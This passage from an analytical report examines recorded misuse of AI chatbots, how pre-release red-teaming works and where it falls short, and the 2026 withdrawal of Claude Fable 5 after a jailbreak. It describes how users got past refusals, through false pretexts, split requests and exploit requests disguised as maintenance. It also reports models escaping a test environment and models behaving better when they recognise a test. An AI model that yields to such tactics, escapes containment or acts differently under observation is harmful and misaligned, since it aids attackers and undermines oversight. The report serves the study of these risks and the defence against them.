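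In another case, classifiers limited a bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help over several weeks. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, were almost unhindered because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such research, and that only verified users should have access to its models' most advanced biological abilities.

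Apart from one distillation case, none of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it was available for less than three months of the period, and the report would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

### Cyberattacks and the 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and matched 13,873 recorded actions to a standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

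Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 people, 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score adds up points for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without any known victim. The researchers did not record how many of these users had to get past a refusal, because they classified what users did with Claude and not how they persuaded it to help.

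In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and their suppliers. According to Anthropic, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then published a service where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

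The activist worked entirely through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. Banning accounts deters attackers less when the accounts belong to someone else. Cutting off a stolen key interrupts the customer's business, while the attacker switches to another key.

Anthropic concludes from such cases that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a year earlier, was more reassuring. It found that attackers used AI to speed up familiar methods, "not gain novel offensive capability". Anthropic also found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique, so the companies differ mainly over how much speed matters. An attacker who can try ten times as many targets in the same time may do ten times the damage using familiar methods.

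### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described a much larger programme of harassment and propaganda that ran partly on Chinese open-weight models.

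The campaign against Takaichi seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views and posts that mostly drew no response. However, the platforms had removed many of the accounts, and OpenAI probably missed some of the activity.

In a Russian operation, a post's reach seems to have depended more on the size of the account's following than on the text. A user had ChatGPT write seven short posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. Views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with more than 600,000. Anthropic found a similar contrast between operations. About 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages to almost no audience, while a Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached listeners every day because it had a radio station.

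Later reports describe campaigns in which AI was a small part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake Israeli think tank that seems to have reached only small audiences. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI exposed a sham research centre in Latin America. Its Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, had written much of the published research, so a model that refused every request would have left most of the centre's work intact.

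Fraudsters also use chatbots for routine office work. OpenAI banned a network, very probably in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men into a fake dating service and then pressed them for increasingly large payments. The network used ChatGPT to write advertisements, analyse its accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The network's own messages suggest hundreds of victims a month and income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. A model could have refused to write the messages that were plainly manipulative, but one that refused to translate business messages would also fail honest companies that need translation.

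Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and solving technical problems. Some pretend to be security professionals, and Google saw this work in one case. Its model Gemini refused to help a user find weaknesses in a computer the user had already broken into. The user then gave an innocent but false reason for asking, got useful information, and kept using the same pretext for several weeks.

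Some users get around refusals by splitting a request into smaller ones. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, ChatGPT blocked direct requests from Russian-speaking users, who then asked for pieces of code that they could assemble into malicious software.

Google also found a case that no developer had reported. Criminals were planning mass attacks with a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google judged from the program's style, including an invented severity score, that the criminals had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the code. It does not believe the model was Gemini. Without a record of the criminals' conversation with the model, nobody outside the group can tell whether they jailbroke a model, disguised their purpose or used an open-weight model. Google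 warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attacks before they began.

### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Interviews can uncover misuse that a developer missed or did not publish. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The interviewees described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosives.

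Former members of both rival factions said their leaders had set up specialist AI units, which ASIS, an association of security professionals, estimates had five to 20 people each. The units asked chatbots questions and passed on the answers as advice. Juelich's interviewees also described training by foreign jihadists. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters, and trainers at such sessions handed out laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the models.

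Such training reduces the average time each attacker needs for a jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours finding a method and teaches it to 40 people, that is about ten minutes of searching per person, plus the lesson. Estimates of how long one attacker needs therefore overstate the time per person in an organised group, at least until the developer notices the method and blocks it.

It is unclear how often Boko Haram needed a jailbreak. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. Juelich wrote that users had got past "some safeguards". But one former member quoted by ADF Magazine remembered simply asking how to build a bomb and getting detailed instructions. Both accounts may be true, since the group used models with very different levels of protection.

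Published accounts conflict on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) places them in 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because people who spoke in 2023 could have used only early chatbots, which knew less and were much easier to jailbreak than the best-protected models are now.

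Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her on how much trust such interviews require. Even so, the interviewees were relying on memory. A former fighter might exaggerate the group's sophistication to seem important, or play down a personal part in an attack. The accounts from both factions support each other's claim that the AI units existed, a simple fact that many members could know. They are weaker evidence that AI made the bombs more powerful, because a fighter who saw a bigger explosion could not easily tell whether it was due to the chatbot's advice, better materials or a more experienced bomb-maker.

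eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions that the group also learned from the internet and from foreign and local fighters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits Juelich's description of AI as an everyday problem-solver. Small improvements in planning and repairs could still matter a good deal, because they could help a group that already kills many people to kill more.

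Other extremist groups besides Boko Haram probably misuse chatbots too. DW cites two researchers who found supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing extremist groups sharing prompts, discussing how to get the answers they wanted and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Incident databases and lawsuits

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database catalogue harms mainly from press reports. They can include cases a developer would prefer not to publish, but they depend on what journalists notice. A rise in entries may reflect more harm, more users or more reporters covering the subject. News stories also seldom include the full conversation, which a reader would need to tell whether the model was jailbroken or simply answered an ordinary request.

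Lawsuits can reveal more of that evidence, because a court can order a company to produce conversations and internal documents. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

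If the allegations about delusions and medical advice are correct, those harms could have arisen without anyone attacking the model. A person with a delusion may want agreement, and an overly agreeable chatbot may provide it if no safeguard prevents it. Some of the suicide cases may be different, if the chatbot first refused and the user then persuaded it to answer.

### How much of the harm needed a jailbreak

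The cases below are the ones with the best evidence of how the user got help.

| Case | How the user got help | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | Instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | At least 25,000 people talked with disguised AI personas |
| Cambodian romance scam | Largely routine business tasks | Possibly hundreds of victims a month |
| Rockets in Yemen | Hid the purpose and split up the work | One test launch, apparently a failure |
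| Virus research platform | Sent refused requests to another company's model | Research continued, with no known attack |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Went ahead without ChatGPT after a refusal | Very little public attention |
| Report on ten Chinese citizens | Tried again after a refusal | Guidance on controlling ten named people |
| Attacker using Gemini | Gave a false reason after a refusal | Help with phishing and break-ins, damage unknown |

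Only the last two cases clearly involved a jailbreak, and neither seems to have taken much skill. Boko Haram's training suggests that jailbreaks also helped the group get answers, though nobody knows how many.

These cases make the argument's first premise a weaker explanation of present harm. A model that nobody could jailbreak would still have written the dating-app messages and the scammers' translations. To prevent those, a developer has to look at what an account does over weeks, or a bank or app store has to notice the fraud. The virus platform and the Takaichi campaign show a different limit, because in both cases the model kept refusing and the user turned to other means.

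However, the table cannot show how many people gave up after a refusal, because most of them did nothing worth reporting. It also provides little evidence about the most serious dangers. Developers can reasonably refuse far more requests in biology than in fraud, so a would-be biological attacker is more likely than a fraudster to need a jailbreak, but these records include no biological attack carried out with a model's help. The argument for preventing jailbreaks is therefore strongest for the kind of harm these records cover least, and for that harm it has to rely on expert judgement and trials.

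No one can estimate the true share of misuse that involves jailbreaks by counting published cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people misuse a model and 100 of them use jailbreaks. Repeated refusals attract attention, so the developer catches half of these 100 but only a tenth of the other 900. Its records contain 50 jailbreakers and 90 others, so jailbreaks seem to account for 36% of misuse instead of 10%. The error could also go the other way if the best jailbreaks also evade the developer's monitoring.

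Developers also see only their own users, and choosing which cases to publish adds further bias. A company may prefer cases that make it look vigilant or its competitors look bad. In its report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese rivals of copying Claude, but it also admits that Claude helped the Chinese police after refusing once. That admission makes the report more believable on the cases where Anthropic's safeguards worked.

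### What would have happened without the model

None of the records directly measures uplift, the difference the model made to what people could do, because nobody observed what those who misused it would have done without it. Anthropic's investigators estimate uplift from an attack's speed, scale and depth, and from their experience of what such attacks used to require. They have no comparison group against which to check these informed judgements.

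In the dating-app case, how much difference Claude made depends on what the studio would have used instead. If a hired worker could write 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 workers to match Claude's output over those two weeks. Claude probably saved the studio a great deal of money compared with hiring them. But the studio was already using other companies' models for some tasks, and it might have used an open-weight model to write the messages. In that case, Claude may only have made the conversations somewhat better.

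The records partly agree with the controlled trials, in which models helped considerably with written and computer-based work but gave novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory little measurable benefit. Most recorded misuse also consists of writing, translation and programming. In RAND's cyber trial, nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, while one activist using Claude got inside at least 14 organisations. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the trial's participants had to attack the network they were given, whereas a real attacker can try many organisations and break into the weakest. Some of the recorded attackers also had newer models and years of practice, and reports of notable cases seldom include people who tried and failed. The records are therefore more useful for judging what the most capable attackers have managed than what a typical novice gains, for which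 the trial is a better guide.

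## How red-teaming before release works and what it misses

Developers usually learn of misuse only after someone has attempted it. In red-teaming, friendly testers look for ways to misuse a model before the public can use it.

### The steps of an exercise

The developer first chooses which harms to test for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions a team should settle before it starts, including which version of the model it will attack, which safeguards are already in place and how much risk would be acceptable. It is easier to set that level of risk honestly before anyone has seen the results.

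The developer then recruits testers and decides what they can see and how long they have. Both decisions can change the result a great deal. Testers who can see each classifier's verdict, as AISI's could, have an advantage over testers who see only what a customer sees. A short time limit makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can keep trying for months.

Testers save their conversations during the attack so that others can repeat what worked. A judge decides which attempts succeeded, and someone has to rank the successes by severity. A success rate counts a rude joke and a working attack program equally, but the developer should deal with the program first. A sensible ranking depends on how many other requests the same method unlocks, whether the model's answer is correct, and how much that answer adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

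To repair a weakness, the developer can train the model on the successful attacks, change what a classifier blocks, or restrict who can use a risky ability. Testers then repeat the old attacks to check the repair, invent new ones to see whether it stops those too, and send harmless requests to measure over-refusal. New attacks are essential, as AISI showed when it kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's repairs.

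Finally, the company decides whether to release the model to everyone, give it to a small group or hold it back.

### Crowd workers and the effect of training

In their 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's chatbots. In each attack, a worker talked with a chatbot for about four turns, tried to make it say something harmful, and rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per attack. The researchers did not define harm, so the workers used their own judgement.

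The workers did not know which of four kinds of chatbot they were attacking. Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Kind of chatbot | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model saw one example conversation first | Size made no clear difference |
| Prompted | The model saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | Not significantly harder to attack than the plain model, at any size |
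| Best of 16 | The model wrote 16 replies, and a scoring model chose the least harmful | Hardest to attack at every size, but often evasive |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewarded replies that the scoring model rated highly | Harder to attack as the model grew |

Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that the example conversations made a model much safer. But red-teamers, who could respond to what the chatbot said, found no significant benefit. This is a good argument for red-teaming, because with fixed questions alone, Anthropic would have trusted a weak safeguard too much.

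Only models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger. But most of the attackers were not specialists, and each attack was short. AISI later found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a developer cannot assume that a larger model will be safer.

About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their ideas. Feffer and colleagues note that crowd workers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful output was easy to get, which may leave harder subjects untested. Crowd workers are good at finding the offensive or unethical replies that an ordinary user might receive, but most could not tell whether instructions for growing a virus were correct.

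### Experts, automated attackers and outside organisations

A virologist could judge those instructions and would know whether they went beyond a textbook. Feffer and colleagues found that expert teams generally had looser limits on time and computing than crowd workers, and that developers sometimes gave the experts versions of a model without safeguards. FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5 showed that skilled attackers also find jailbreaks much faster than random search does. But experts are scarce and expensive, and a virologist may not notice that a model is unusually willing to help with fraud.

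Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could do much of the red-teaming. One model wrote test questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive answers. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the method also showed that the chatbot discussed some groups of people offensively and revealed private information from its training data.

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems in which the judge's verdict goes back to the attacking model, which revises its prompt and tries again. Some systems train the target alongside the attacker, so that both improve. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts and repeat them on every new version of a model, which would be too expensive with human testers.

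The main limitation of automated red-teaming is that it finds only the failures its judge can detect. Feffer and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on existing collections of offensive replies covers only certain kinds of offence. People have also been better than automated systems at attacks that develop over a conversation. Purpura and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human panels far outperformed the automated attackers it tested, although researchers have since built systems for this kind of attack.

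Governments and outside firms recruit their own experts and build their own automated tools. They can test several companies' models in the same way, as AISI and FAR.AI do, and they have less to lose than the developer from an unwelcome result. A government may also know of threats it cannot describe to a company. But outsiders generally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

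### Release reviews in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it. Before employees can use the model more freely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. One kind of test replays records of employees' programming work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). By this stage the model has the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public product.

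Before public release, OpenAI uses an automated system to attack its most advanced models again. It also reviews the alerts that monitors raised while employees used the models, and publishes the main test results in a system card. Outside organisations, such as AISI, also test the most capable models.

The required safeguards depend on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the High level for a particular danger until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any area. Anthropic also ties its safeguards to thresholds.

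At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet safety standards, and the company acknowledges that stronger requirements for evidence are slowing its releases. These delays suggest that the reviews are more than a formality, although the people who decide whether a model is ready work for the company that will profit from it.

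OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them "an aspirational north star", and its first guidelines cover training rather than release.

### The value of testing early

A developer that finds a weakness before release can repair it before any attacker uses it and without disrupting customers. The benefit is roughly

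chance that testers find the weakness × days it would otherwise stay open × harm per day.

Suppose testers have a 50% chance of finding a weakness that would cause $10,000 of harm a day. If the developer of a closed model would otherwise find and fix it after 30 days, testing is worth an average of $150,000. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies. If attackers kept using those copies for three years, testing would be worth an average of about $5.5 million.

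However, the second figure holds only if the repair lasts, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away. Red-teaming such a model is therefore most useful if the developer is willing to withhold it when the results are bad, or to train it again without the dangerous material.

Early testing has wide support. The UK government has advised companies that red-teaming can help them decide how to train, secure and deploy their models. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

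Testing just before release is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved, so checking finished products would not have caught the problem. The incident was not a jailbreak, since no user was trying to get past a refusal, but it shows that a company testing a powerful model's hacking ability has to contain the model as well as red-team it.

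### Vague aims and selective reporting

Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises on models including OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. They also criticised a 2023 US executive order that mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the results.

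They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to treating it as an answer to every concern about AI safety.

A team can answer much of this criticism by stating in advance what counts as failure. FAR.AI, for example, set a fixed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal, so anyone can see whether a model failed. Open-ended searches are still necessary because nobody can list every failure beforehand. But a company should not present an open-ended search that found little as evidence that the model is safe against a danger nobody specifically tested.

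Selective reporting is harder to excuse. The organisations behind the six exercises published specific examples of harmful output for only three of them, and the complete set of attacks for only one, Ganguli and colleagues' study. Reporting problems have continued. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found that organisations use different test procedures, numbers of attempts, judges and ways of reporting, which makes their models difficult to compare.

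Developers have a good reason to withhold working jailbreak prompts, because publishing them would help attackers. That reason does not apply to the number of attempts, the hours testers spent or the share of attacks that still work after repairs. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers set the number of attempts in advance, which would make it harder for a company to choose the most flattering result afterwards.

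### Testers who depend on the developer

An outside tester may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays for its work or controls its access. OpenAI's latest arrangements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), reduce this problem but don't remove it. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company, mostly studying whether models misbehave on their own and whether OpenAI would notice. Still, outsiders who test for jailbreaks face the same questions about access and publication.

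Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week project. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if those models are the most dangerous.

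Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

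The agreements include some protection against censorship. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

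Such terms help readers see where evidence is missing but do not provide that evidence. Testers also face pressure besides money, since any tester that wants another invitation has some reason to be tactful. Transluce, for example, hopes to follow the project with a fuller assessment in 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

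### Repairs and the weaknesses that remain

Developers can fix only the flaws that testers find, and a fix may not cover close variants. Purpura and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI had human panels test it before release, but researchers later got past its safeguards with requests in rarely used languages, which its safety training had not covered. In Kim and colleagues' "purple" experiment, models trained on earlier strings remained vulnerable to newly computed ones.

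Some repairs do extend further, as Han and colleagues' consistency training did against attackers that adapted to it. Even a partial repair can be worthwhile if it makes the next jailbreak take days instead of minutes, but that depends on how many weaknesses of similar difficulty remain.

A developer could estimate this by having two teams search independently and counting how many of their findings match. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population. They mark the animals in one catch and count how many marked ones appear in the next. The formula is

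estimated total = (found by the first team × found by the second team) / (found by both).

Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and 10 of the weaknesses are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only two of their findings match, the estimated total is 150, and about 117 remain. Repairing everything the teams found would make an attacker's search much harder in the first case but would make little difference in the second.

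The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are easier to find than others, because both teams will find many of the same easy ones. Teams that have read the same papers are especially likely to overlap. A developer can therefore use the method to learn that many weaknesses remain, but not to establish that few do.

### Tests that differ from real use

Businesses usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation customers have with a model. It might tell the model to be cheerful or act as an accountant. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether such instructions affect jailbreaks. They prepared three kinds of attack against seven small open-weight models without a system prompt, then sent the same attacks to each model with a system prompt that gave it one of five personality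 traits.

A system prompt that made Llama 2 conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, but it raised another's by only four percentage points and left the third's unchanged. Traits could also lower the success rate. One attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded 54% of the time without a system prompt but only 2% of the time with one of the traits. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded, whatever the personality.

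In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality traits made the attack more successful. But this would happen 97% of the time if each trait were equally and independently likely to raise or lower the success rate, so the size of the changes is better evidence than the count. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share, and these changed a success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

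All seven models are old by 2026 standards, and Park and colleagues tested them without outside classifiers. A separate classifier that never sees the system prompt should be less affected by it. Still, a developer that tests only the default settings could miss a large weakness in a customer's product. The developer can test the system prompts its customers already use, but customers will write others after release.

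A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the red team's attacks as tests and refuses them all, but complies with 5% of the rest. The testers will measure a success rate of 2%, while attackers whose requests do not resemble tests will succeed 5% of the time.

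Tests that copy real work, such as OpenAI's replays of programming sessions, should be harder for models to recognise as tests. Apollo's research concerns models that might work against their developers, so it is unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts jailbreak tests.

### What 3,000 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its lower bound on cost, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million attempts would still produce 1,000 successes.

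| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Successes this would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. But to show that it is no more than about one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a success, and only an automated attacker could realistically make that many.

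Real tests also provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If the 3,000 attempts are ten rewordings each of 300 ideas, and all rewordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the team has made only 300 independent attempts, so the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. The limit also rises if the judge misses successful attacks. Missing the same share as FAR.AI's judge did would raise a limit of 0.1% to about 0.13%.

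Most importantly, the calculation covers only attempts like those the testers made. Real attackers change their approach when they fail and share what works. If someone finds a universal jailbreak on the 5,000th attempt, their chance of success on the next one is far higher than 0.1%, because the same method will work on most later requests until the developer blocks it.

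## Jailbreaks found after release and the rules that followed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after a long red-teaming effort, and withdrew it three days later because of a jailbreak. The case tests the argument's third premise, because outsiders found a jailbreak that testers had either missed or not thought serious. It came as lawmakers were deciding whether to make testing compulsory, and it led to proposals for grading and reporting jailbreaks.

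### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

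Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their method made the task look like ordinary software maintenance. On the afternoon of 12 June, after learning of their report, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, timed the cutoff with a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. The model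 stopped answering just before 10 p.m. Washington time, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

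### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. At least eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company also objected to the standard behind the order, saying that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

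Anthropic called what the researchers had obtained routine defensive work. That description fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit code, because the company's later description of its safeguards put exploit development in the high-risk band, which it intended Fable 5 to block. The code may have been harmless in practice if Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but the classifier had still let through a kind of output it was supposed to stop.

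The government has explained much less. Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models, and CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. These accounts explain why officials were alarmed, but not what they thought an attacker could do with Fable 5 that was impossible with GPT-5.5. The officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish.

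If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier prevented little harm, because the requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred executives, including some from Google and Adobe, wrote to the government within two days asking it to lift the ban. They said the ban had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the suspension shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. These people were not neutral, since they wanted the product back, but any recall does take time away from defenders.

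Cooperation with government testers was voluntary, and a lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government worried that developers would have little reason to cooperate if they expected inaccurate findings and a drastic response. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised the law firm's clients that developers may now need a way to check where their users come from.

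### What the testers had looked for

Red-teaming did not prevent the Amazon researchers' discovery, but Anthropic had mainly been trying to make universal jailbreaks difficult to develop, not to eliminate narrow ones. No public information about the case shows that Anthropic failed to do this. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when it tested the model in July for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

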